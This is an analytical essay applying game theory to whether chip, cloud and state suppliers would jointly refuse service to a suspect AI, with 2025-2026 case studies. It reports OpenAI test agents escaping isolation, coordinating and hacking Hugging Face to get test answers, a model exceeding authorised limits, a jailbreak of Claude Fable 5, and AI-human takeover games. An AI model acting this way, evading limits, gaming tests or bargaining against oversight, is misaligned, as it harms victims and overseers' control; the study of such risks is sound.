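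Narrowing the range halfway through a game seems to help less. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. The threshold was either $120 or a random amount between $0 and $240. In round six, when players had already had five rounds to learn not to rely on each other, some of the groups facing an uncertain threshold received a warning that narrowed the range. A range of $108 to $132 increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably, and a range of $84 to $156 did not help.

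For a suspect AI, the threshold is the number of suppliers that have to refuse for refusal to work. If the ten suppliers from the earlier cases, at the same suspicion of 10%, know that all ten have to refuse, a supplier that breaks a joint refusal gains 10 but adds an expected loss of 50. If every number from one to ten is equally likely, breaking it adds an expected loss of only 5, so each supplier serves. Joint refusal holds when there are fewer than five equally likely numbers, or fewer than ten at a suspicion of 20%. Greater suspicion can therefore make up for less knowledge of what the AI needs.

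The threshold for refusal differs from a climate threshold in several ways. Suppliers can study it more directly, by finding out where the AI runs and which firms could replace each other. For some inputs, such as advanced chips, the threshold is already fairly clear. But unlike a climate threshold, it could be deliberately hidden, because an AI with secret copies or a secret host would make the number of necessary refusals look smaller than it was. The threshold would also change as the AI learned to do without people.

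The more serious difference is that the players in these experiments knew the danger was real. The uncertain loss ranged from €10 to €20 and never included zero. In the game with a known threshold, a player who contributes nothing while the others contribute their share saves €5.25 and loses €15. If the €15 loss were only a possibility, contributing would be the better choice only if the probability of the loss were above 35%. The finding that uncertainty about the damage is harmless therefore does not cover suppliers who doubt there will be any. The less likely they think the damage is, the smaller their expected loss, and if they think it unlikely enough, the game is no longer a coordination game, even when everyone knows the threshold.

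### When nobody knows who was behind an attack

Suspicion of an AI would often begin with an incident that had several possible explanations. RAND ran its exercise on such an incident four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks had occurred around the world. The players had no information about who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

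The players could not tell whether China, terrorists or an AI was behind the attack, and their preferred responses depended on the answer. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that required an assertive response, including steps to forestall Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. An attack by terrorists might call for a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before the AI spread. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

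They could not determine whether more attacks were coming, which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut those systems down. They also asked for ways to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and for estimates of how the emergency measures would affect the economy. Even after they learned that AI agents were responsible, they did not know the agents' goals.

The players would have strengthened the defences of critical infrastructure and isolated data centres that might be compromised, no matter who was responsible. Isolating a data centre is close to refusing service, so a government might be willing to act against machines on its own territory before it knew who was to blame. The uncertainty did more to hurt the chances of cooperating with China, which joint refusal might well require.

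The example of two states that might host an AI shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a state thinks an attack was equally likely to be the work of the AI itself, a rival state or terrorists, so its suspicion of the AI is one third. If the AI's help is worth 100 whoever was to blame, the state should refuse to host it when it thinks the rival is at least 60% likely to refuse if the AI is to blame. But if the rival was behind the attack, the AI's help in the coming conflict might be worth 200. The help is then worth about 133 on average, and the threshold rises from 60% to 80%.

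All the players took American roles, so the exercise can't show how officials in Beijing would have interpreted the same attack. In the second turn, the players also received the answer they most wanted, whereas a real government might never get an answer it trusted.

### The cost of a false alarm

Most refusals at the levels of suspicion discussed here would be mistakes in hindsight. Refusing can still be the right policy, just as it can be right to evacuate a building for an alarm that is usually false. The supplier's calculation includes the payment it gives up but not the losses of the AI's users, who might include hospitals or power companies. But it also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would probably be much larger.

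The quality of the warning signs matters as much as the size of the loss. Suppose that one AI in a hundred is dangerous, and that a certain warning sign appears in 90% of dangerous AIs and 5% of harmless ones. A supplier that sees the sign should raise its suspicion from 1% to about 15%, well within the range that makes the two-supplier example an assurance game. If the sign appears in 20% of harmless AIs, the supplier should raise its suspicion only to about 4%, and the suppliers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Frequent false alarms can therefore leave suppliers in a prisoner's dilemma even when the AI is dangerous. Waiting for a second sign helps if the two are independent. Seeing the more accurate sign twice would then raise suspicion to about 77%.

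*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes the harm that containing an AI could do. The proposed measures fall into three classes. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The middle class includes denying the AI computing infrastructure, which is roughly what joint refusal would do. The most severe includes shutting down power and production, which could have catastrophic side effects but is meant to prevent an even worse outcome. A long power cut could shut off life-support equipment and stop the supply of food and medicine.

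Gruetzemacher does not cover how to detect a loss of control and verify that it is real, and those steps would determine how often false alarms occurred. But the proposed backup power and stocks of food and medicine would make any shutdown less harmful, whatever its cause. Officials who knew the harm was manageable would be more likely to order a shutdown, and refusing service would make sense at a lower level of suspicion.

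Suppliers would give up even less by refusing briefly. For incidents in which no AI is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic interventions that people can quickly reset, like a halt in trading on a stock market. Suppliers could suspend service while investigators examine the AI. Suppose that the suspension takes up a tenth of the period, that investigators can work only if nobody is running the AI, and that they detect a dangerous AI half the time and never mistake a harmless one for dangerous. If one of the two suppliers keeps serving, the investigation fails, and both serve afterwards. That supplier gains 3 during the suspension but gives up a chance to halve the danger. Joining the suspension is better for it when suspicion exceeds about 1.2%, compared with 6% for refusing outright.

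The suspension would have to end at some point. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before neutralising the threat recreates the original danger, but a harmless AI contains no threat to neutralise, and investigators who find nothing can't be sure that the AI is harmless. In this example, a clean result would lower a suspicion of 10% to about 5%, just under the 6% threshold, and the suppliers would resume service. The same result would lower a suspicion of 20% only to 11%, and they might keep a harmless AI switched off indefinitely.

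## What a supplier gains by serving a suspect AI

Optimists and pessimists also disagree about how much a supplier gains by serving the AI. In the two-supplier example, doubling the 30 that a supplier earns by serving alone would double the 6% threshold. Most of the gain is ordinary payments from the company that runs the AI, which suppliers can count on. The AI might also offer something of its own, but suppliers would find that offer harder to value and much harder to believe.

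### What suppliers earn from AI today

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment in the three months to 25 October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. According to Libnanews' *Nvidia*, very large cloud operators bought $60.1 billion of it. Specialised AI cloud firms, industrial companies and other businesses bought the other $47.5 billion, almost tripling their purchases in a year.

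A few buyers account for much of this. Three direct customers, which Nvidia does not name, provided 14%, 11% and 11% of its revenue in that quarter, so the largest spent at least $15 billion. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) gives shares of 16%, 15% and 13% for the top three over the previous six months. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* says the company relies more and more on a few buyers, some of which may cut back. The top three's share was slightly lower in the latest quarter, but a supplier that gets 36% of its revenue from three customers still has reason to keep each of them happy.

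These shares overstate what it would cost Nvidia to refuse one AI. A direct customer may be a firm that builds servers for many companies, and each of those companies may run many AI systems. Nvidia could also sell the chips to someone else, as long as buyers are competing for them. If demand weakened, refusing would cost more. Nvidia has committed to $390 billion of future supply and capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and Libnanews reports that most of the increase is for memory. Nvidia would owe much of that money even if it had no customers for the finished chips.

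Cloud firms are in a similar position because they have already bought their machines. Suppose a firm rents machines to an AI for 10, of which 7 covers buying the machines and 1 covers running costs such as electricity and staff. Its profit is 2, but refusing the AI saves only the running costs, so the firm gives up 9 until it finds another tenant. A firm that had borrowed to equip a data centre for a single AI developer might not survive the wait. The risk is probably greater for specialised AI cloud firms than for very large operators, which have other lines of business.

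A supplier that refuses one AI may also lose the developer's other business. Suppose the developer spends 40 with each of two suppliers on systems that nobody suspects, and will move all of it to one supplier if only that supplier agrees to serve the suspect AI. Serving alone then brings in 70 instead of 30, and refusing alone costs 40. The game now remains a prisoner's dilemma until suspicion reaches 14%. Even at 20%, where it is an assurance game, refusing is worthwhile for a supplier only if it thinks the other is more than 62.5% likely to refuse, compared with 12.5% without the threat of losing other business. But the developer can only punish a supplier that refuses alone, because if both refuse, it has nowhere to move its other systems.

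The developer may not want to punish a supplier for refusing. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that an AI company's strongest incentive is to switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ even partly from the company's, because a replacement with more similar goals would be worth more to it. Their article is about conflict between people and AI in general. If they are right, a cloud firm that refused a suspect AI might soon rent the same machines to the AI's successor. This would help the firm only if the developer shared its suspicion, and the developer may have reasons to explain the warning signs away.

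### Sharing the business and having it alone

In the example, a supplier earns 10 when both serve and 30 when it serves alone, and this gap creates the prisoner's dilemma. Such figures could arise if two suppliers split an account worth 20 equally. A supplier with the whole account would earn 20, or 30 if it could also raise its margin by half.

A supplier can take over the whole account only if it has spare capacity. If both suppliers' data centres are full, one that serves alone keeps the half it already had and gains only from the higher price, for a total of 15. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma from 2% to 3%, instead of from 2% to 6%. A shortage of computing power therefore strengthens the optimists' case for two reasons: a supplier can easily replace a customer it refuses, and it has little room for customers that others refuse.

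Competition has the opposite effect. If ten firms split the account of 20, each earns 2, but a firm that serves the AI alone can still earn 30. The prisoner's dilemma now begins at a suspicion of 0.4% and still ends at 6%. The ten firms would sign an agreement to refuse at almost any level of suspicion, because each would give up only 2, but below 6% each would have reason to break it.

### What the AI itself could offer

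A very capable AI could offer a supplier help worth far more than the money it pays for service. Salib and Goldstein imagine humans giving an AI some computing power to use as it likes, in return for the cure to a deadly cancer. A chipmaker might want better chip designs, and a state might want military research or help defending its networks.

The effect of the AI's help on the game depends on whether the help loses value when a rival has it too. Suppose the AI gives help worth 50 to each supplier that serves it. If the help is just as useful when others have it, as a medicine would be, it adds 50 to the payoffs of both serving alone and serving together. The suppliers are then in deadlock up to a suspicion of 12% and in a prisoner's dilemma only between 12% and 16%. If the help is only an advantage over the rival, it disappears when both serve, and the prisoner's dilemma runs from 2% to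 16%. Suppliers offered a medicine may not want joint refusal, whereas suppliers offered an advantage would want it but would struggle to maintain it.

Some kinds of help are also easier to check than others. A chipmaker can build a small batch of a new design and see whether it works, but a state can't easily tell whether the software defending its networks has a hidden flaw. The more the state suspects the AI, the more likely a flaw must seem, so suspicion makes the AI's help less valuable as well as making catastrophe seem more likely. In the earlier example of two states, hosting the AI alone was worth 100, and the states faced a prisoner's dilemma until suspicion reached 20%. If the help is instead worth 100 from a harmless AI and −200 from a dangerous one, that limit falls to 12.5%.

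An AI has no money of its own to pay a supplier. Under current law AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, so whatever an AI earns belongs to its developer. A supplier that took money from the AI without the developer's consent might have to give it back. Salib and Goldstein add that a contract between a person and an AI is at best unenforceable today, and forbidden if it conflicts with what the AI company wants.

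### An agreement with no one left to enforce it

The difficulty has causes beyond the current law. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2024 preprint by Salib and Goldstein, describes a game in which humans and an AI with different goals each choose to attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by switching the AI off, retraining it or taking complete control of it, and the AI attacks by permanently disempowering humans.

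| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI leaves humans alone** | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| **The AI attacks** | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000. The exact numbers are illustrative, and the preprint acknowledges that the situation could also be modeled as an assurance game or as a game of chicken, in which each side does worst if both attack.

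The two sides can't solve this by promising not to fight, because the loser couldn't enforce the promise. If the AI broke it and won, there would be no courts and perhaps no people left to bring a case, and if humans broke it, the AI would be gone.

A legal right for the AI not to be switched off doesn't solve the problem either. Each gain for the AI is an equal loss for humans, so humans would be tempted to withdraw the right as soon as their losses became large. It would also work only for some payoffs. In the game above, humans could promise that if the AI didn't attack, they would treat it well enough for it to prefer obedience. This would take at least 1,000 of the 5,000 they would get by attacking it, but they would still do better than by leaving it alone. If they would get only 3,999 by attacking, they would keep at most 2,999 and do better by leaving it alone.

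As a remedy, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, sue for damage and, above all, make enforceable contracts for ordinary goods and services. In their example, a buyer pays 3 for something that is worth 6 to him and 1 to the seller, and both end up with 3. Each would do better by taking the other's goods or money and giving nothing in return, unless a court makes cheating leave a party worse off than keeping the bargain. The deals are small enough to enforce and can be repeated indefinitely, whereas an attack happens only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

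Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, but Salib and Goldstein expect the two sides to cooperate because both would gain so much more by cooperating.

Discounting could mean that no number of trades is enough, though the preprint, which ignores it, suggests that including it would generally just raise the number needed. If there is more than a 0.06% chance after each trade that there will never be another, even an endless series of trades is worth less than 5,000. That chance is equivalent to about 20% a year if the two sides trade every day, and about 3% a year if they trade every week. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, which works out at 7% a year or more. If trade ended when the AI no longer needed people, the result could depend on something as arbitrary as how often they traded. The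 payoffs are invented, so this shows only that the remedy is sensitive to how long the AI expects to need people.

Salib and Goldstein think an AI could remain a good customer for a long time. Even an AI better than humans at everything might hire them, just as a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour pays an accountant $300 for a tax return she could finish herself in half an hour. An AI short of chips could use its chips for whatever it valued most and pay people to look after the machines. But people need energy to live, so an AI short of energy would have reason to take the power supply for itself. By this argument, a power company has more reason than a chipmaker to doubt that the AI will remain a good customer. Salib and Goldstein also accept in the preprint that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to trade with anybody.

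### Deals between an AI and a supplier

This work concerns conflict between AIs and humans, mostly humans who own the AI. A supplier that neither owns nor made the AI has less power over it than the humans in the game do, because the AI may find another supplier. A trade that benefits both the AI and the supplier may leave the rest of the world worse off.

Enforceable contracts could thus make joint refusal harder, because suppliers could believe an AI's promises, which would raise T, the payoff from serving alone. But an AI that could earn what it wanted by trading would have more to lose from a joint refusal and less reason to do anything that might cause one. The preprint suggests that the law could recognise an AI's contracts only as long as the AI did not use its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. Courts could then stop enforcing its contracts with suppliers once there was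 good evidence against it, although somebody would have to judge that evidence.

Recent discussion of deals with misaligned AIs is mostly about what people might offer the AI. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to offer money or computing power to an AI that has been secretly working against its developer, in return for honest work or evidence of what it has done. Such a deal could also affect suppliers, because if an AI handed over solid evidence of its own scheming, they could all become more suspicious at the same time.

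The article reports one experiment, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic. They tested whether Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would be more honest if it could object to tasks it did not want to do. In some cases an objection also came with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering the chance to take its objection to Fish. The experiment tested how a model responds to offers, so it gives a supplier no reason to expect a model to keep its own promises.

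Several of the difficulties that Transformer raises would also apply to a supplier. Researchers often deceive AI systems in tests, so an AI could not easily tell a genuine offer from another test and may not believe it. It is also unclear who is making the promise on the AI's side, since a deal with one running copy may not bind the others. Developers also replace their models, so a promise to pay in three years may fall to a successor that never agreed to it.

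### Paying first or paying later

Suppose an AI offers a supplier something valuable in return for a year's service, and no court will enforce the deal. If the AI delivers first, the supplier can keep what it received and stop the service. If the supplier serves first, the AI can refuse to deliver.

The supplier is more tempted to stop if it expects the AI to depend on it less each year. Salib and Goldstein describe the same problem between humans and AI. A party that expects to lose its advantage has reason to act while it still has it. An AI that understands this would be reluctant to pay much in advance.

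The AI and the supplier could exchange help for service in small instalments, such as a month of each at a time. Neither would then gain much by cheating, and a cheater would lose the next instalment. The promised help is therefore credible and raises T by its full value, although the total is limited by how long the two need each other.

Suppose instead the AI promises that, if it ever takes control, it will protect the only supplier that served it, cutting that supplier's loss in the catastrophe from 1,000 to 400. A supplier that fully believed this would serve alone up to a suspicion of 15%, rather than 6%. At a suspicion of 10%, it would have to believe there was at least a two-thirds chance that the AI would keep its word. But once in control, the AI would have no reason to fear the supplier and, if it could run everything itself, no need for its help.

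The size of an AI's promise is no evidence that the AI will keep it, because an AI that doesn't intend to pay can promise any amount. A supplier that multiplied an enormous reward by a small chance of receiving it could talk itself into serving almost any AI. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the AI would treat the supplier no better than those who refused, or worse, since a former supplier might know how to stop the AI.

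The offer is also evidence about the AI. Suppose half of all dangerous AIs would privately offer a supplier a reward for continuing to serve them, but only 2% of harmless ones would. A supplier that thought there was a 4% chance the AI was dangerous should raise that to about 51% when it receives such an offer. If the supplier is certain to get a reward worth 100, serving alone would be worth 110 at a 4% chance of danger. At 51%, it is worth −125, and the suppliers are in an assurance game. An offer that comes through the developer as part of an ordinary contract would not be evidence of danger in this way.

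| What the supplier would receive | Why it might believe the offer | Effect on T |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payments from the developer | Courts enforce the contract | Rises by the full amount |
| Research that the supplier can test, month by month | It can stop if the results are poor | Rises by the value of the research, unless the offer itself raises suspicion |
| Military help that the state cannot check | It can only wait and see | Rises less as suspicion grows |
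| Payment later, while the AI still needs the supplier | The AI would lose its service by not paying | Rises by less than the amount promised |
| Reward or protection after the AI has won | Nothing would make the AI pay | None, if the supplier thinks ahead |

A suspect AI's worthless promise can still do damage, because if one supplier believes it and serves the AI, a competitor does better to serve the AI too, even if the competitor knows the promise is worthless.

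## What firms and governments did about AI systems under suspicion in 2025 and 2026

Firms and governments have had to decide several times whether to keep running or serving an AI system that worried them. Only one of the best-known cases involved fear of losing control of the system. The others involved fears of hackers, foreign surveillance or offensive images, which give a supplier different reasons to refuse service.

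### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured hacking skill, and OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to get online and leave each other messages, then went looking for the answers to their test. Many already had the right answers but carried on because they misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test. Some agents judged the break-in unethical and declined to join.

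OpenAI listed causes it could hope to fix, such as training that had rewarded cheating. But it also described the agents' behaviour as misaligned and called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. The episode is good evidence that AI agents will get around human limits to finish a task, but weaker evidence that they want power over people, since they were after a test score.

The warning signs were slow to reach anyone who could act on them. One OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. In early July OpenAI's security staff made repairs without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not tell Hugging Face that its own agents were responsible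 until 20 July. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the FBI by then.

Neither OpenAI's account of the break-in nor that of Modal, a cloud firm caught up in it, mentions any chip or computing supplier refusing to go on serving OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that suppliers would not act against a dangerous AI. OpenAI had begun to stop the tests two days before it announced its agents' part in the break-in on 21 July, so a supplier that cut it off on hearing the news would have removed little danger. Suppliers matter most when a developer can't or won't stop its own AI.

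The two-supplier example assumes that a supplier knows whom it is serving, and Modal's case does not fit that assumption. One agent got into an application that a Modal customer had left open to the internet, ran its own code there and used it as a base for later attacks. In *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, Modal says that its own platform was never compromised and advises customers to require a login and restrict outgoing traffic. Modal does not mention cutting anyone off, and it is hard to see whom it could have cut off, because the agents had no account with it. Nolan adds that the agents used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on four services, routing traffic through one and storing data in another. An AI that can take service in this way doesn't need a supplier to agree to serve it. The harassment site Kiwi Farms similarly relied partly on hosts that did not know what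 they were hosting.

Hugging Face had the easiest decision. The intruders paid it nothing and harmed it directly, so shutting them out was its best choice whatever anyone else did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company revoked the stolen credentials, tightened the controls on its systems and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

### What OpenAI's pause cost

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security and safety work and locked away the model that had done most of the damage. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures.

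More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter in late July asking the US government to back an international effort to pace the automation of AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company gives up much less by asking for a joint slowdown than by pausing while its competitors keep training.

OpenAI's private losses explain its pause better than shared fear does. The company expected many outside models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon, so stopping its own training could only have delayed the general danger. Its private losses were much clearer. The agents had taken control of part of its research computing, lawmakers were already drafting bills, and another break-in would have been hard to excuse. In the two-supplier example, private losses of this kind can make a supplier refuse even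 when its competitor serves. As the developer and owner of the AI in question, OpenAI had more to lose than a cloud firm would.

The pause was also temporary. In September OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI remained competitive despite the delays. The AI blogger Zvi notes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra equals Anthropic's Fable on one index of capability and trails it slightly on another.

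One of OpenAI's new rules works like a small refusal policy. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects the staff on duty to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Whoever wants to keep the AI running therefore has to show that it is safe. The rule is sensible when a stop lasts a few hours and does little harm. In the earlier example of a brief suspension, joining the refusal was worthwhile at a suspicion of only 1.2%. The rule would be much harder to apply to a cloud firm's largest customer for months.

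### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced an American company to take a leading AI model off the market after a warning from one of the company's suppliers.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop people from using its hacking abilities. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted organisations. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. Researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable to get past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that the hacking abilities of other companies' models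 also concerned him.

On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. It then imposed export controls, which required official approval before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everybody by 10 p.m. that day. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

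Amazon is a supplier in the sense used here, because its cloud offers Anthropic's models to customers. Although it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, it warned the government about Fable. It did not stop offering Fable on its own. Google and Microsoft also offer Anthropic's models through their clouds, so Amazon would have lost customers by dropping Fable while the others kept it. A warning to the government could affect all the sellers at once. Amazon may not have planned this, since Herrera and Nolan write that it is unclear whether Jassy expected the controls at all. Still, a supplier that would lose customers by refusing alone can sometimes inform someone with the power to stop every supplier.

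The government and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how much the withdrawal would reduce the danger. Officials maintained that the jailbreak gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the jailbreak had turned up only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic later tested could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report, including one of its own older and smaller models and the non-American Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable did not make hackers less dangerous, and Δ, the difference that refusal makes, was close to zero.

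On Anthropic's view of the facts, the industry was in deadlock over this jailbreak. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases, and it clearly preferred that they all keep selling. A legal order backed by civil and criminal penalties settled the matter anyway. The government did not need the agreement of any cloud firm or chipmaker because Anthropic obeyed. The case would be harder if an AI's developer refused to obey or no longer controlled it.

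Anthropic's rivals did not withdraw their own models in response to the restrictions on Anthropic's. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

The suspension at first looked very expensive for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to the company. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that half to three-quarters of the damage to Anthropic's worst-case prospects disappeared once the government lifted the controls. Its pessimistic estimate of the company's value after 90 days of trading recovered from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed at about $1.1 trillion. These are forecasts, and nobody can observe what the company would have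 been worth without the ban. But Anthropic went public in November, and the sale set records. A refusal of less than three weeks seems to have done little lasting harm to a firm with a strong product.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Its four criteria are how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can already do (a quantity close to Δ), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The scale does not cover signs that an AI is out of control. A similar scale for those signs would help suppliers who wanted to refuse together, because each would then know roughly what evidence the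 others would act on.

### A warning or a feud

The Fable case also shows how hard it can be to tell a sincere alarm from an attack on a rival or critic. Months earlier, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" without exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelling the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American business. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. Herrera and Nolan also report that security agencies distrusted Anthropic for expanding access to Mythos, in one case to a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The firm widely named in the press denied any such link.

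The officials may have been sincere about the jailbreak, but a foreign government watching these events could reasonably have wondered whether Washington feared the model, the company or China. It would have had the same doubts about an American request to join in refusing service to an AI.

About three months after its dispute with Anthropic led to a break, the Pentagon claimed that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models (Fortune 2026). The Pentagon had reason to make the change sound easy, but if the claim is roughly right, even a military that relied heavily on one AI could replace most of it within months. This supports the optimists' argument that refusing one AI means losing much less than giving up AI altogether, at least while other companies offer models of similar quality.

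### Fears about privacy and content

In early 2025 several governments restricted DeepSeek, a chatbot from a Chinese company of the same name. Italy's data protection authority acted against it over its handling of personal data, and Australia and Taiwan kept it off government devices. In the same weeks Microsoft and Amazon added DeepSeek's R1 model to their clouds. Because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, they could run it on their own machines without sending customers' data to China.

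The cloud firms were in a deadlock game. None of them had reason to want a joint refusal, because running the AI on their own machines removed most of what the governments feared. This does not show that they would also serve an AI suspected of planning a takeover, since hosting it themselves would help keep data at home but would not make its aims less dangerous.

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Both restored access after receiving promises of better safeguards.

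Governments could refuse alone in these cases because each refusal protected the country that made it. Australia's ban kept Australian files from DeepSeek whether or not other countries banned it too. Refusing alone does not protect a country in this way against an AI takeover.

| Case | What people feared | Who stopped service | Nearest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents | Loss of control | OpenAI itself | Refusing alone pays, at least for a short time |
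| Claude Fable 5 | Hackers misusing the model | The US government, by order | Deadlock among the companies, ended by a penalty |
| DeepSeek | Loss of private or secret data | Several governments | Refusing alone pays for governments; deadlock among cloud firms |
| Grok | Sexualised images of real people | Indonesia and Malaysia | Refusing alone pays |

No row of the table clearly shows an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because no group of suppliers has yet faced a danger that they all took seriously and that only joint refusal could remove.

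### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging slower AI development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk agreed with him. Days earlier, a researcher leaving Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

If these men mean what they say, their companies are not in deadlock, because each would prefer that all of them slow down. Their agreement does not show whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, since a company in either would welcome a general slowdown. It would also be easy to agree in public while expecting nothing to come of it.

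Anthropic's conduct over Fable is more informative. In June it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so under a fair and transparent law. After regaining access, it asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all the leading developers. This request implies that it does not trust its rivals to hold back without rules. But a law could supply either the assurance needed in an assurance game or the penalties needed in a prisoner's dilemma, so the request is consistent with both games.

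President Trump replied on 14 September that he could not remember the leaders of any industry asking for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". But companies in a prisoner's dilemma have good reason to ask for a rule that binds them all, and such a rule need not bankrupt any of them.

His view of takeover matters more for joint refusal than his view of regulation, because the US hosts much of the world's AI, and a host state that sees no danger of a takeover has no reason to refuse an AI on that ground. Yet once the same administration believed that hackers could exploit Fable, it took only a day to act against it. Governments may therefore be easier to persuade with evidence that an AI is breaking into banks than with evidence that it might one day seize power, even when both are true of the same AI.

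### What the suppliers say they want

These statements come from companies that build AI. Nvidia and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, are closer to being the kind of supplier whose refusal would matter, although Amazon also develops AI models.

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips did not have kill switches and should not, partly because attackers could find and exploit them. A month later Richard Ho, then head of hardware at OpenAI, an Nvidia customer, told a conference that the ability to shut down an AI "has to be built into the hardware". According to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*, he said that safety work in software assumes people can still unplug the hardware, and he did not want to rely on that assumption with models he called devious.

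This disagreement affects how much one supplier's choice can change the danger. The monopolist chipmaker in the earlier example kept serving at a suspicion of 10% because the AI could do most of its harm on the chips it already had. If the chipmaker had a switch to disable those chips, its expected loss from serving would rise from 5 to 50, against a gain of 10, and it would refuse. The switch would also make its products harder to sell, since few governments want computers that a foreign company can turn off. Nvidia may be right that hackers would be a danger too, and an AI skilled at hacking might find the switch itself.

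Nvidia does sell other means of control. On 28 September 2026 it launched Sentry, a hardware-level product to monitor AI agents and quarantine those that go outside their boundaries, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

In an essay published in November 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman argued for containment. According to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, he compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which drivers need as a last resort but do not rely on for everyday safety. He argued that engineers should build systems whose results are controlled "regardless of what's running inside them", and that an agent should have at most the permissions of its user, and often fewer. He also thought that being responsible might include halting new models even when competitors released theirs without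 proper testing. TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026) adds that Garman thought hype about AI made people worse at managing risk, and that he told customers not to give in to fear.

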